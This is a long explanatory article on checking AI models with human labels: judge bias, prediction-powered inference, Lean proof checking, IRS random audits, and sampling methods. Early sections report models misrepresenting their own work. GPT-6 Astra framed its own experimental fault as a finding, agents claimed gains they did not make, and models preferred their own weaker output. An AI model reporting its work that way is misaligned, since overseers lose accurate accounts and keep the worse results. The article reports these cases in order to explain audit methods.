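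One weakness of this study is that Yang and colleagues used AI judges to decide which answers were equally good. To check the judges, they had three experts sort 1,000 answers into groups of similar quality. The AI judges and the experts agreed on 79.8 percent of pairs, in a sample the researchers had deliberately made difficult. This agreement supports the method, but the AI judges may still have made errors that would affect the measured bias.

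Epoch AI's latest test compared the work of six models with people's. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that no model met the standard Epoch expects of its employees on any task, not even the two that lead Epoch's index of benchmark scores. Epoch graded the work by hand and found that the models preferred their own output to better human work.

This finding comes from a small set of tasks at one organization. It doesn't show whether the models favoured their own work because it was theirs or because they failed to recognize good research. Either way, a developer who let the models choose would have kept the worse work, and only human grading revealed the mistake.

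### Errors that several judges share

Developers can combine several judges so that one corrects another's mistakes. Suppose three judges each grade 20 percent of answers wrongly, and their errors are independent. A majority vote is then wrong on 10.4 percent of answers. But if half of each judge's errors fall on the same answers and the rest are independent, the majority is wrong on 13.1 percent. Adding more judges of the same kind can't reduce this below 10 percent, because all of them are wrong on the same tenth of the answers.

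Awuni and colleagues cite 2024 research which found that a varied panel of judges can do better than a single judge, and 2026 work which found that shared errors make panels less diverse than they appear. They also cite a 2025 study in which judges favoured models that behave like themselves. In their own data, using a different panel changed 18.5 percent of pairwise results compared with a panel balanced across model families.

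Agreement between judges cannot rule out shared errors. Yang and colleagues' two scoring models came within one point of each other on 91.4 percent of answers. They could have agreed just as often if both had overrated the same style of writing, so the comparison with human experts was necessary.

In Epoch's October test, GPT-6 Astra ran an experiment on other models but limited the length of their output so strictly that 22 percent of the runs returned no answer. It presented these failures as an important finding about the models instead of a fault in its own set-up. A judge that misread the results in the same way would have missed the error and praised the report.

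Models' reports of their own success are also unreliable. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) tested whether AI agents could invent a training technique as good as a recently published human one. The agents achieved at most 15 percent of the human technique's gain, and the article warns that AI "will claim otherwise". The researchers could measure the gain directly, so they didn't need to trust a judge.

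### Correcting many machine grades with a few human ones

Developers often have machine grades for a large set of outputs and human grades for a small part of it. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) explains that the human grades alone are too few for a precise estimate, and that the machine grades alone give a biased one, partly because AI judges avoid extreme grades.

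*Prediction-powered inference*, which Anastasios Angelopoulos and co-authors introduced in 2023, combines the two. In its simplest form, it uses the hand-graded outputs to measure the judge's average error and corrects the overall average by that amount:

corrected mean = judge's mean on all outputs + (people's mean − judge's mean on the hand-graded outputs)

Suppose an AI judge gives 10,000 outputs a mean grade of 0.82. People also grade 300 of them, chosen at random. On those 300, the judge's mean is 0.81 and the people's mean is 0.74. The judge is therefore 0.07 too generous on average, and the corrected mean is

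0.82 + (0.74 − 0.81) = 0.75

To calculate how uncertain this is, suppose every grade is either pass (1) or fail (0). Among the 300, the judge passed 30 outputs that people failed and failed 9 that people passed. Treating the two parts of the estimate as independent, which is nearly true, their variances add:

variance = (variance of the judge's grades / 10,000) + (variance of the human-minus-judge differences / 300)

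= 0.148 / 10,000 + 0.125 / 300

= 0.000015 + 0.000417

The standard error is the square root of the variance, about 0.021, which gives a 95 percent confidence interval of about 0.71 to 0.79. The 300 human grades account for about 97 percent of that variance, so more machine grades would barely narrow the interval, as the table shows.

| Human grades | Machine grades | Standard error, in percentage points |
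|---|---|---|
| 300 | None | 2.5 |
| 300 | 10,000 | 2.1 |
| 300 | 1,000,000 | 2.0 |
| 600 | 10,000 | 1.5 |
| 1,200 | 10,000 | 1.1 |

In this example, the 10,000 machine grades are worth nearly 150 more human grades. They would be worth more if the judge agreed with people more closely, because the differences between its grades and theirs would vary less. Without the human grades, the developer would calculate a narrow range of 0.81 to 0.83 and have no sign that it was too high.

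A later version, called PPI++, adjusts how much weight the machine grades get, according to *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (2026). The estimate becomes

people's mean + λ × (judge's mean on all outputs − judge's mean on the hand-graded outputs)

Setting the weight λ to 1 gives the original method, and setting it to 0 leaves out the judge's grades. The best weight here is about 0.7, which gives an estimate of 0.747 with a standard error of about 2.0 points. If the judge's grades were unrelated to people's, the best weight would be 0.

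Another approach treats the judge like an imperfect medical test. In the example, the judge passes 96 percent of the outputs that people pass and 38 percent of the outputs that people fail. At those rates, it would pass 82 percent of all outputs if the true pass rate were about 76 percent, which is close to the other estimates.

### Which outputs people need to grade

The correction works only if the judge's average error on the hand-graded outputs matches its average error on the rest. In the earlier table, the judge passed 74.6 percent of the old model's answers, and people would have passed 70 percent. If a developer subtracted that 4.6-point difference from the new model's pass rate, it would fall from 93.8 to 89.2 percent, but the true rate is still 70 percent. Grading more of the old model's answers would only make the developer more confident in the wrong number.

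Having people grade only the 62 answers that the judge rejects would be worse. They would agree with the judge on all of them, so the correction would be zero and the estimate would stay at 93.8 percent.

The human grades must therefore come from an audit sample of the model's current outputs, including those the judge passed. A developer needs a new sample after a major change to the model, the judge, the scoring guide or users' tasks. Most methods of this kind assume that earlier grades don't influence which outputs people grade next. Some newer versions allow earlier grades to influence that choice, but the calculation has to account for how the developer chose each output.

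The method also corrects the judge only towards the human graders' verdicts. In Awuni and colleagues' study, two researchers with graduate training agreed on 266 of 400 pairs. Random disagreements like these make the corrected estimate less certain, but if most graders prefer a confident wrong answer to a cautious correct one, the estimate will share that bias.

### Mathematics: labels from a proof checker

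Mathematics has a source of labels that doesn't depend on a grader's opinion. *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (Hales, 2026) explains that every step of a *formal proof* has been checked against the basic rules of logic, usually by a computer. Lean, the best-known program for this, accepts or rejects proofs by the same rules whether a person or a model wrote them. A developer can therefore use Lean's results to evaluate or reward a model that produces far more proofs than mathematicians could read.

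Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog for mathematicians learning Lean, examines the 722 papers OpenAI released in October 2026. About 45 percent came with Lean code. OpenAI withdrew three papers because of a sign error, and none of them had Lean code.

People still have to check that the formal statement matches what its author meant. The post gives a faulty version of Fermat's Last Theorem, in which aⁿ + bⁿ never equals cⁿ for natural numbers a, b and c when n is at least 3. Lean's natural numbers include zero, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³, so the statement is false unless it excludes zero. Lean accepts the faulty version as well formed but would reject any attempted proof. A statement that is easier to prove than the intended theorem is more dangerous, because Lean can accept a proof of the wrong result.

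For about 38 of the 290 OpenAI theorems with Lean code, the code doesn't state the paper's main theorem, and OpenAI never said that it did. For example, one paper presents a proof of Lech's conjecture, an algebra problem from 1960, but its Lean code covers only a corollary, so Lean has not checked the main result. A developer who counted all 290 as checked proofs of the papers' main results would mislabel about 13 percent of them.

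Reading the statement is usually much less work than reading the proof, but it can still take a long time. The company Axiom has proved the classification of finite simple groups in Lean. The file with the statement relies on more than 250,000 lines of code, about 5,600 of which contain the crucial definitions. The post's author has not met anyone who claims to have carefully checked all the definitions of one important set of groups. He considers the existence of the proof the strongest evidence that the statement is right, presumably because a garbled version would probably be false and so have no proof. This inference is reasonable, but it gives people less reason to read the definitions.

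A formal proof may also differ from the written proof it accompanies. *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation* (Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen, 2026) shows that OpenAI's formal proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move, does not correspond to its written proof. The formal proof still establishes the formal theorem, but a mathematician who reuses a step from the written proof can't assume that the proof checker, Lean, has verified it. The paper also proves that no general procedure can resolve every ambiguity in written mathematics. This is a worst-case result, so it doesn't show how often translations into formal mathematics go wrong in practice.

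### The case for machine grading

Machine grading is cheap enough to leave money for human checks. At the prices Yang and colleagues give, grading 10,000 outputs would cost about $390 by machine and $25,000 to $37,500 by people. Human grades for 300 outputs would cost $750 to $1,125. These prices are for short chatbot answers, and experts who assess a research project or a 3D design would cost much more per output. Machine grading is therefore more attractive for such tasks, but a machine judge is also more likely to miss something in them.

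The argument that AI judges are consistent is weaker. An AI judge doesn't get tired. On MT-Bench, an early test of AI judges, GPT-4 agreed with people 80 to 85 percent of the time, about as often as people agreed with one another. On GDPval, OpenAI's test of professional work, the automated grader agreed with experts about 5 percentage points less often than they agreed with each other. But when Awuni and colleagues reversed the order of two answers, their judges changed their choice of winner 55.4 percent of the time, more than the 50 percent expected from random guessing. Developers can run each comparison in both orders and count a reversal as a tie, but this discards any real difference the judge detected. A judge can also give the same wrong grade every time, which repeating the test won't reveal.

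The case for machine grading is strongest where people grade poorly or can't grade at all. Anthropic's formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem has 13 million lines, too many for anyone to check by hand. The Xena post reports that the proof compiled only on a machine with 96 processor cores and 500 gigabytes of memory, but that machine checked every step.

Tasks without a formal checker are harder to judge. Dolan (2026), in *AI-written peer reviews outscored top human experts in blind comparisons*, reports on a Harvard working paper in which both an AI judge and former journal editors usually preferred AI-written reviews of unpublished research to reviews by well-paid experts. The editors' verdict matters because an AI judge might simply favor AI writing. Their verdict suggests that models can now assess research more usefully than many of the people developers would hire to check them.

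But a preferred review may have missed the paper's real mistakes. Researchers could test for this by planting errors in papers and counting how many each reviewer finds. For tasks that experts grade poorly, a developer needs outcomes like these counts in the audit sample, because 300 more expert opinions would repeat the experts' mistakes.

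## Tax audits: random checks kept alongside targeted ones

The US Internal Revenue Service (IRS) chooses most of the tax returns it audits by how much unpaid tax it expects to find, so those audits supply labels only for returns that already looked suspicious. Since the 1960s, with one long interruption, it has also audited some returns at random. It uses the results to build the score it selects returns with and to estimate how much tax goes unpaid. In the 1990s it stopped the random audits but kept using the score, and official records show what happened to the score when it got no new random labels for more than a decade.

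### How random audits produce the selection score

The score comes from a set of formulas called the Discriminant Function (DIF) system. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, describes much of the method in *Tax Administration* (1996):

1. The IRS draws a random sample of returns, and examiners work out the correct tax for each.
2. Analysts sort the returns into classes by income and type of return. In the 1990s there were ten classes.
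3. Within each class, analysts separate the returns with errors large enough to justify an audit from the rest. The threshold ranged from $500 for some people without a business to $10,000 for some businesses.
4. Analysts fit a formula that uses the entries on a return to tell the two groups apart.
5. The IRS applies the formula to every new return and audits those with high scores.

The formulas reduced wasted effort on audits. The *no-change rate*, the share of audits that leave the tax bill unchanged, fell from over 46 percent in 1969 to about 15 percent in 1992.

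The IRS does not use the results of its targeted audits to update the formulas. Officials told GAO that the IRS couldn't use them because the audited returns were not a random sample. But excluding every targeted audit probably wastes information. *Integrating Reward Maximization and Population Estimation* (Henderson, Chugg and colleagues, 2022) found that adding non-random audits to a small random sample improved a model's selection of returns to audit.

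### The round that the IRS cancelled

The first random programme was the Taxpayer Compliance Measurement Program. Examiners checked every line of each sampled return, and until 1988 the IRS used the results to update its audit-selection formulas for individual returns every three years. The last round for individuals covered about 50,000 returns for the 1988 tax year.

For 1994, the IRS planned a much larger round of 152,534 returns, 92,185 from individuals and the rest from small corporations and partnerships. It expected to spend $558 million on staff and to forgo $1,452 million that the same auditors could have collected from targeted audits. Together, that is about $13,000 a return, nearly three-quarters of it forgone revenue.

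Congress, taxpayer groups, paid tax preparers and the media objected to the cost and to the burden on honest people, who would have had to document every line of their returns. According to the IRS, examinations in these studies usually took twice as long as ordinary audits. On October 23, 1995, the IRS postponed the round indefinitely, also citing its budget, and never carried it out.

GAO had defended the programme in *Tax Compliance*, arguing that earlier rounds had helped the IRS direct billions of dollars of enforcement spending and had led to legal changes that raised billions a year. It estimated in 1996 that a smaller round, auditing 33,388 sole proprietors and corporations, would cost $153 million in staff and $397 million in forgone revenue, and would still update the formulas for those businesses.

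### Selection with ageing formulas

The IRS kept scoring individual returns with formulas based on 1988 data. GAO's *Tax Administration* (2002) reports that the no-change rate, the share of audits that leave the tax owed unchanged, rose for audits chosen by formula from about 19 percent for returns filed in 1994 to 24 percent for 1998 returns. The IRS projected 27 percent for returns filed in 2005.

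In *National Research Program* (2002), the IRS blamed the old data. That explanation is plausible, because tax law and taxpayers' behaviour had both changed, but there was no comparison group with up-to-date formulas. Changes in the skill or workload of examiners could also have affected the rate.

The no-change rate also measures only one kind of mistake, auditing people who had complied. The IRS could not count the evaders it passed over, just as the lender could not count the good customers it refused. The IRS did not use DIF scores for partnerships and S corporations, whose owners pay the tax on their profits, because the underlying audits covered returns filed in 1982 and 1985.

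### The National Research Program

Random audits resumed with returns for the 2001 tax year, under the National Research Program (NRP). The plan covered about 49,000 of 129 million individual returns, and the IRS designed it to avoid the objections that had ended the earlier programme. Examiners first checked each return against data that the IRS or others already held. They expected to accept about 8,000 returns without contacting the taxpayer, settle 9,000 by post and examine 30,000 face to face, mostly checking the lines they could not verify otherwise.

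Lighter checks can miss errors, so the IRS also planned full line-by-line audits of 1,683 returns, 561 from each of those three groups. It could then compare the results to estimate how much the lighter checks missed and correct for it.

The random sample has since shrunk, as figures in GAO's *Tax Gap* (2024) show.

| Tax year | Approximate sample | Main change |
|---|---|---|
| 2001 | 45,000 | First NRP sample |
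| 2006–2015 | 12,500–14,200 a year | Estimates combine three years |
| 2016 | 3,400 | Only cases needed to estimate improper payments |
| 2017–2018 | 4,000 a year | New minimum sample size |
| 2019 | 8,000 | Half chosen by the old method, half with AI |
| 2020 | 1,500 | AI-informed sampling only |
| 2021 | 4,000 | 1,500 across all returns, 2,500 aimed at high risk |

The IRS attributes the reduction in 2016 to declining resources. Under the new method, AI models predict each return's risk, and the IRS draws two samples. The first has 1,500 returns. Every return has some chance of being selected for it, which satisfies the overlap condition, and the IRS groups returns to learn about kinds of non-compliance it has not seen recently. The IRS picks the other 2,500 because the models predict a large change in tax.

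The part of the sample that covers everyone is therefore about a tenth of its 2015 size. Other things being equal, random error in the estimates would be about three times as large. Better grouping and combining several years of data could make up some of the difference, but estimates for small groups will still be less precise. The sample used to include more than 2,500 claims for the Earned Income Tax Credit, which supports low-paid workers, and now includes fewer than 500 a year.

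The IRS dropped the old method after 2019, before it had evaluated the new one. GAO reports in its updates to *Tax Gap* (2024) that the IRS wrote an evaluation plan in October 2024 but had paused work on validating the models by May 2025 because of competing priorities.

### From audited returns to the tax gap

The *tax gap* is the difference between the tax that people and businesses owe and what they pay voluntarily and on time. The IRS put it at $496 billion a year for 2014 to 2016. Random audits provide the largest part of that figure, underreporting by individuals:

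1. Analysts weight each audited return by how many others it represents. This gave $145 billion a year in unreported tax.
2. They compare examiners who have each audited at least 15 returns with the same kind of income, and estimate what the best examiner would have found on every return. This raised the figure to $278 billion.
3. They add separate estimates for other taxes, for people who file no return and for people who report their tax correctly but don't pay it.
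4. For later years, they generally apply the same rates of compliance to a larger tax base. The IRS (2024) projected a gap of $696 billion for 2022 in this way.

Nearly half of the estimate for individuals is therefore income that examiners did not find. A random sample makes the audited returns representative, but the labels can still be wrong. In one trial, the IRS had specialists review returns with incomes above $30 million, and they generally found different problems than the usual examiners did. If none of the usual examiners can spot a scheme, comparing their results will not reveal it.

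The projections also assume that compliance has stayed the same since 2016, so they cannot show whether people have become more or less honest.

### Staff cuts and the programme in 2026

The number of IRS staff who conduct audits and collect tax fell 36 percent, from 27,217 in fiscal year 2024 to 17,517 by January 2026, according to inspector general figures reported by CFO Brew. Between fiscal years 2024 and 2025, new audits of individuals fell by 30 percent and audit revenue fell from $10.0 billion to $6.5 billion. NPR's *The IRS slashed its staff. One result?* (2026) reports that audits of partnerships fell by 76 percent between 2023 and 2025.

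The agency's chief executive, Frank Bisignano, told lawmakers that technology is helping it target audits more efficiently. The totals don't clearly support this, since revenue fell slightly faster than the number of new individual audits, but much of a year's revenue comes from audits that began earlier. A drop in the no-change rate, the share of audits that end with no change to the tax owed, would be better evidence. Only random audits could show whether evasion had moved to returns with low scores.

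It is unclear how much the cuts have reduced the random sample. In 2024, officials expected it to stay at 4,000 returns a year, and in August 2025 the IRS completed a memo on its annual sampling method. The IRS had planned to publish new tax-gap figures in summer 2026. But on September 25, GAO's *Tax Fraud* (2026) still listed 2022 as the latest year with an estimate of total tax owed, so the new figures had probably not appeared. In *Delayed IRS Tax Gap Estimates Could Obscure Policy And Staffing Impacts*, the Tax Policy Center urges the IRS to publish them on schedule.

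Delays matter most when the law changes. In 2025, Congress created temporary deductions for tips and overtime pay but did not require employers to report the amounts for the first year. By April 14, 2026, 25 million filers had claimed the overtime deduction. In *The State of Federal Tax Administration in 2026*, Holtzblatt (2026) says this is far more than the Tax Policy Center's estimate implied, which raises concerns about errors. She expects that Congress will not have reliable compliance data before the deductions expire at the end of 2028.

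### Choosing audits for revenue and measurement together

With fewer examiners, a random audit is more likely to replace a profitable one. Henderson and colleagues, some of whom worked at the IRS, tested whether one set of audits could both raise revenue and measure the tax gap. Their method, *adaptive bin sampling*, predicts how much unpaid tax an audit of each return would find, groups returns with similar predictions into bins, and audits more from the bins with higher predictions. It selects returns at random within each bin, and every bin has some chance of being sampled.

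An invented example with 600 audits shows how this works.

| Predicted risk | Returns | Audits | Average unpaid tax found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 7,000 | 60 | $500 |
| Medium | 2,000 | 180 | $3,000 |
| High | 1,000 | 360 | $10,000 |

The audits find $4.17 million, an average of $6,950 per audit. Weighting each bin by its number of returns gives an estimate of $1,950 for the average taxpayer. Auditing 600 returns entirely at random would find only about $1.17 million. However, each audit in the low bin represents about 117 returns, so finding an extra $100,000 in one of those 60 audits would raise the estimate by 60 percent.

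Henderson and colleagues tested the methods on NRP audits from 2006 to 2014. The IRS had already audited these returns, so the researchers knew the result for any return a method might choose. Each method picked 600 returns a year from a pool of more than 10,000 and received the results a year later. All the methods began with two years of random audits. The table shows averages and standard deviations over 20 runs.

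| Method | Unpaid tax found | Bias of estimate | Spread of estimate | Audits finding under $200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All random | $12.7m | 1.5% | 14.7% | 53.1% |
| Highest predictions only | $43.6m | 16.4% | 8.8% | 36.5% |
| Highest predictions, 10% random, estimate from the model | $41.3m | 6.1% | 7.5% | 38.3% |
| Same audits, estimate from the random ones only | $41.3m | 4.3% | 37.4% | 38.3% |
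| Adaptive bins, set for revenue | $41.5m | 0.4% | 31.0% | 37.6% |
| Adaptive bins, set for precision | $40.5m | 0.6% | 24.5% | 38.3% |

The more precise version of adaptive bin sampling found 7 percent less tax than choosing the highest predictions, but more than three times as much as random selection. The differences in revenue between the targeted methods were within the margin of error.

An unbiased estimate can still be far from the truth in any one run. Counting both bias and spread, the typical error is about 25 percent for the more precise bin method, 19 percent for choosing the highest predictions, and 10 percent for adding a few random audits and relying on the model. On these figures, the last option gives the most accurate single estimate, but Henderson and colleagues consider it unsuitable for many public uses because nothing guarantees that its bias will stay small. Averaging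 several years would reduce random error but not a persistent bias.

The researchers also tried a bonus for uncertain cases, like the one in the hiring study. The bonus led to more audits of people with high incomes but did not raise more money. The model's errors were larger for high incomes, which may have made those returns look more worth exploring than they were.

Auditing the returns with the highest predictions may also work less well outside this test. The pool was a fresh random sample each year, and the method audited about 6 percent of it. The IRS audits a far smaller share of all returns, so a kind of return that the model wrongly scores low could go unaudited for longer.

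### The burden on compliant taxpayers

Random audits fall on many people who have done nothing wrong. At the 53 percent rate in the table, a sample of 14,000 would include about 7,400 taxpayers with little or nothing more to pay. Henderson and colleagues cite research suggesting that such audits can make people less compliant afterwards.

Outdated formulas also burden compliant people. Suppose the IRS selects 200,000 audits a year by formula, and random audits prevent the five-point rise in the no-change rate seen in the 1990s. That would spare 10,000 people a fruitless audit each year, more than the 7,400 in the random sample. With fewer than about 150,000 formula-selected audits a year, the random sample would cause more fruitless audits than it prevented. Staff cuts that reduce formula-selected audits therefore weaken this argument for a large sample, though checking returns against existing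 records first can reduce the burden.

The stronger argument is that random audits can show how common a problem is among people nobody suspects. These audits show that taxpayers misreport about 1 percent of income when employers or others report it fully and withhold tax, but 55 percent when there is little or no such reporting. An estimated 37 percent of people who reported losses or no income for 2014 and 2015 did have income. Targeted audits can uncover individual cases, but the IRS could not use them alone to estimate how common such cases are.

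Such findings can also reduce evasion without more audits. Compliance data from the 1970s showed that many people were claiming dependants they were not entitled to. In 1986, Congress began requiring an identification number, usually a Social Security number, for each dependant. According to the IRS, taxpayers then claimed 5 million fewer dependants a year.

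## How much exploration and auditing to buy, and where to spend it

The IRS gives up revenue when it audits a random return instead of a suspicious one. Any organization that samples cases to check a model faces a similar trade-off, and it can use simple arithmetic to estimate roughly how much it gives up for each gain in precision. It also has to decide which cases to sample, because some labels are much more informative than others.

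There are three main ways to sample:

- *Fixed-rate exploration* decides the same small share of all cases against the model's recommendation. Google's *Rules of Machine Learning* recommends it for filters. If a spam filter blocks 75 percent of spam, letting a random 1 percent of all messages through lowers that figure only to about 74 percent.
- *Directed exploration* takes more cases where the model is uncertain, as Stripe did with blocked payments near its cutoff.
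- An *audit sample* leaves the decisions alone and has people check a random set of them. It can recover unseen outcomes, such as an undiagnosed disease, but not prevented ones, such as repayment of a loan that nobody made.

Fixed-rate exploration becomes less attractive as a filter improves. The 1 percent sample increases the spam that reaches users by 3 percent when the filter blocks 75 percent of spam, and by 19 percent when it blocks 95 percent. At the higher blocking rate, Google suggests a much smaller sample, used only to measure performance, and considers 10,000 examples enough for an accurate estimate.

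### Inverse-probability weighting

Let yᵢ be the outcome of case i, with 1 for a default and 0 for a repayment, and let pᵢ be the chance that the lender observes it. To estimate the number of defaults among all cases, the lender adds up yᵢ/pᵢ for the cases it observes. A case with a 1 percent chance of being observed therefore counts as 100 cases. On average, each case contributes

pᵢ × (yᵢ/pᵢ) + (1 − pᵢ) × 0 = yᵢ

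The sum is therefore right on average, even if some cases are far more likely to be sampled than others. Statisticians call this method *inverse-probability weighting*. *TS-Neyman* (2026) describes the Horvitz–Thompson estimator, which uses these weights, as a standard tool when cases have unequal chances of being sampled.

Suppose 60,000 applicants a year score below a lender's cutoff, and the lender approves 1 percent of them at random. Of those 600 borrowers, 120 default. Each of the 600 represents 100 applicants, so about 12,000 of the 60,000, or 20 percent, would have defaulted if all had received loans. Borrowers above the cutoff were certain to get a loan, so each of them counts once. With these weights, the lender can train one model on both groups.

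### Cases with no chance of selection

The method fails when pᵢ is zero, because the case never appears in the sample and weighting can't replace it. Suppose the lender leaves the 10,000 lowest-scoring applicants out of its lottery. Of these, 40 percent would default, compared with 16 percent of the other 50,000. Accepting 1 percent of the 50,000 produces 500 loans and 80 defaults, so the weighted total is 8,000 defaults instead of 12,000. Accepting 10 percent would make the estimate more precise, but it would still be centered on 8,000.

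*Off-policy Bandits with Deficient Support* (Sachdeva, Su and Joachims, 2020) proves that when a company uses old records to estimate how well a new policy would do, the estimate leaves out the expected results of every action the old policy never took. No amount of data corrects this. In the paper's example, results range from −1 to 0, a good policy averages −0.1 and a bad one −0.7. If the bad policy takes untried actions at least 60 percent of the time, a company with unlimited data may still choose it over the good one, because the estimate counts every untried action as 0, the best possible result.

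"Off-policy Bandits with Deficient Support" compares three remedies: forbidding untried actions, filling the gaps with predictions, and limiting how often a new policy can take untried actions. The last worked particularly well in the paper's experiments. All three make old records safer to use, but none shows how the 10,000 excluded applicants would have repaid. Learning that requires overlap, which means giving each kind of applicant some chance of a loan.

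### The price of 600 labels

The lender's estimate of 20 percent comes with a margin of error. For a share p estimated from n random cases, the 95 percent interval is about

p ± 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n)

With a default rate of p = 0.2 and a sample of n = 600 loans, the margin is 3.2 percentage points. If a default costs $2,000 and a repaid loan earns $300, the 120 defaults cost $240,000 and the 480 repaid loans earn $144,000. The sample therefore costs a net $96,000, or $160 per label. Because the margin shrinks with the square root of n, halving it takes four times as many loans.

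| Random loans | 95% margin, in percentage points | Net cost |
|---|---|---|
| 150 | ±6.4 | $24,000 |
| 600 | ±3.2 | $96,000 |
| 2,400 | ±1.6 | $384,000 |

Whether the sample is worth $96,000 depends on what the lender might do differently because of it. At these amounts, the lender breaks even at a default rate of 13 percent, so the sample confirms that it should not accept all 60,000 applicants. But the lender might find a profitable group among them. If 10,000 of the refused applicants would default only 8 percent of the time, each loan to them would earn an average of $116, or $1.16 million a year in total. If the sample had a one in 12 chance of finding such a group, the expected profit from a year of lending to it would cover the sample's cost. But the lender would have only about 100 labels from that group, with a margin of error of 5 points around the 8 percent, so it would probably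 want a second, more focused sample before it changed its policy.

The margin of error depends on the number of labels and hardly at all on the number of applicants. A lender that refuses only 6,000 people a year would need almost as many random loans for the same precision, so it would have to accept nearly a tenth of the people it would otherwise refuse. Exploration is therefore much more burdensome for small organizations.

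### When an audit finds no errors

If reviewers check 300 random decisions and find no errors, the 95 percent upper limit on the error rate is about 1 percent. This follows from the *rule of three*, which puts the limit at about 3/n when there are no errors in n cases. If the true rate were 1 percent, the chance of 300 correct decisions in a row would be 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5 percent. The formula above would wrongly give a margin of zero.

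An error rate of 1 percent may still be too high, because a system that makes a million decisions a year could be making 10,000 errors. Reviewers would need about 3,000 clean audits to lower the upper limit on the error rate to 0.1 percent. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide for medical researchers, advises readers of a report of no harm to ask how thoroughly the investigators looked. If reviewers notice only half of the errors in the decisions they audit, 300 clean audits put the limit at 2 percent rather than 1 percent.

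### Testing to choose between two options

Some organizations need to choose between two options, such as two versions of a model, and don't need a precise estimate of either. Feit and Berman (2018), in *Test & Roll*, work out how many people to include in a test when everyone else will then receive whichever option did better. A larger test makes a mistake less likely but gives more people the worse option along the way. The best number for each option is

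n = √(Nk²/4 + (3k²/4)²) − 3k²/4

If there are 60,000 people in total, and the variation in individual results is 10 times the prior uncertainty about each option's average result, the company should test each option on about 1,150 people. With four times as many people in total, the number to test on each option only roughly doubles, to about 2,380.

The sample size for a conventional significance test doesn't depend on N, the total number of people (here 60,000). If about 20 percent of people have the outcome, the company would need about 25,000 people for each option to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a one-percentage-point difference. That would leave fewer than 10,000 people to benefit from the result. A smaller test will more often miss a small difference, but when the difference is small, choosing the worse option does little harm.

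The formula assumes that the company decides only once, that conditions don't change, and that the company knows equally little about both options. It therefore doesn't apply directly to the lender, who already knows that refusing a loan earns nothing. More generally, the best sample size grows more slowly than the population the decision affects.

### Dividing labels between kinds of case

An auditor can often get more precision from the same budget by sorting cases into groups, or *strata*, and sampling some more heavily. Under *Neyman allocation*, the auditor assigns labels to each stratum in proportion to its size times the standard deviation of its outcomes, because large strata affect the total more and varied ones need more labels to estimate precisely.

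Suppose a model makes 100,000 decisions. It is confident about 90,000 of them and wrong on 1 percent of those. It is unsure about the other 10,000 and wrong on 30 percent. The overall error rate is 3.9 percent. The standard deviation of the errors is about 0.10 in the confident group and 0.46 in the unsure group, so a budget of 600 labels divides as follows.

| Method | Labels for confident cases | Labels for unsure cases | 95% margin, in percentage points |
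|---|---|---|---|
| In proportion to size | 540 | 60 | ±1.4 |
| Neyman allocation | 397 | 203 | ±1.1 |
| Unsure cases only | 0 | 600 | None for the whole |

The proportional split would need about 980 labels to be as precise as Neyman allocation. Neyman allocation still assigns two-thirds of its labels to cases where the model is confident. Checking only the unsure cases would reveal nothing about the other 90,000.

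If labels cost more in one stratum, the classical rule also divides by the square root of the cost, so a stratum where labels cost four times as much gets half as many. *Industrializing Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) describes software that can set such a budget in money and give each case its own chance of selection, in proportion to a measure of uncertainty. Because those chances are known, the auditor can still use inverse-probability weights. The upper-confidence-bound rule in the hiring study also favours uncertain cases, but it selects the top scorers and gives the rest no chance, so its results can't be reweighted to represent everyone.

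Auditors rarely know the standard deviations in advance. *Position* (2025), a paper on AI evaluation, proposes a small pilot in every stratum, followed by Neyman allocation of the remaining budget. This can fail badly where errors are rare. In the example, a pilot of 30 confident cases has a 74 percent chance of finding no errors. The estimated standard deviation is then zero, so the stratum gets no more labels, even though finding no errors in 30 cases is compatible with an error rate of up to 10 percent. Setting a minimum number of labels for every stratum prevents this.

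In one dataset in *Human Evaluation with Automatic Scores* (2026), people's grades did not vary within the five strata with the lowest machine scores, so moving labels elsewhere was the right choice. But the researchers knew this only because they had human grades for every output. The paper also found that the gains depend on the judge and on the set of outputs.

### Today's decision and tomorrow's model

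A label can help an organization choose which model to use now and train the next one. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) tested PORTAL, a system that uses labels for both purposes, in *When Should We Intervene at Test Time?* PORTAL classifies images that arrive in batches. For each batch, it chooses among several prediction rules, such as the original model and versions adjusted to the new images. Every rule makes its predictions before PORTAL requests labels, so a single label tests all of them.

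PORTAL requests labels where the rules disagree and another rule could still beat the current best one. It stops when the labels left in the budget could not change the choice, or when the possible gain is worth less than another label. It then uses the rest of the budget to label random images for training, and also trains on the labels from the first step.

In the main experiment, a model trained on photographs classified a mixture of photographs, art, cartoons and sketches. Each run had 393 labels, and PORTAL used an average of 70.8 of them to choose between rules.

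| How the system chose a rule | Labels used to choose | Accuracy of the chosen rules | Accuracy of the newly trained model alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same rule throughout | 0 | 59.68% | None trained |
| Fewest errors on random images | 393 | 65.91% | 73.03% |
| Fewest errors where rules disagree | 393 | 70.29% | 72.98% |
| PORTAL | 70.8 | 72.64% | 73.03% |

Most of the improvement came from training. The checks lowered the result by 0.39 points here, compared with using the newly trained model every time. Their main value is protection against harmful adjustments. In another test, where images of the same class arrived together, an adjustment that normally helps reduced accuracy from 50.88 to 22.58 percent. PORTAL mostly avoided it and reached 51.28 percent.

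The experiment suggests that an organization should use labels on today's choice only if they could change it, and use the rest for training. Waiting for certainty wastes labels. In a comparison with four rules, a version that stopped only when highly confident used 392.8 labels, against PORTAL's 140.0, and gained 0.04 points of accuracy. *How Many Labels Does Model Choice Need?* (2026) shows that, in its mathematical model, any procedure that always identifies the better of two models on a fixed set of cases has to read nearly all the labels.

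PORTAL's task was easier than a lender's, because a person can label any image afterwards, whereas a lender must make another risky loan to get each label for an applicant it would otherwise refuse.

### Honest forecasts about options nobody takes

Besides their statistical value, random choices matter when the forecaster is a person or company that wants to be paid. In a *decision market*, experts forecast the result of each option, and a decision-maker picks the option with the best forecast. The experts earn money for improving the forecasts, but only the chosen option produces a result, so forecasts about the others are not scored.

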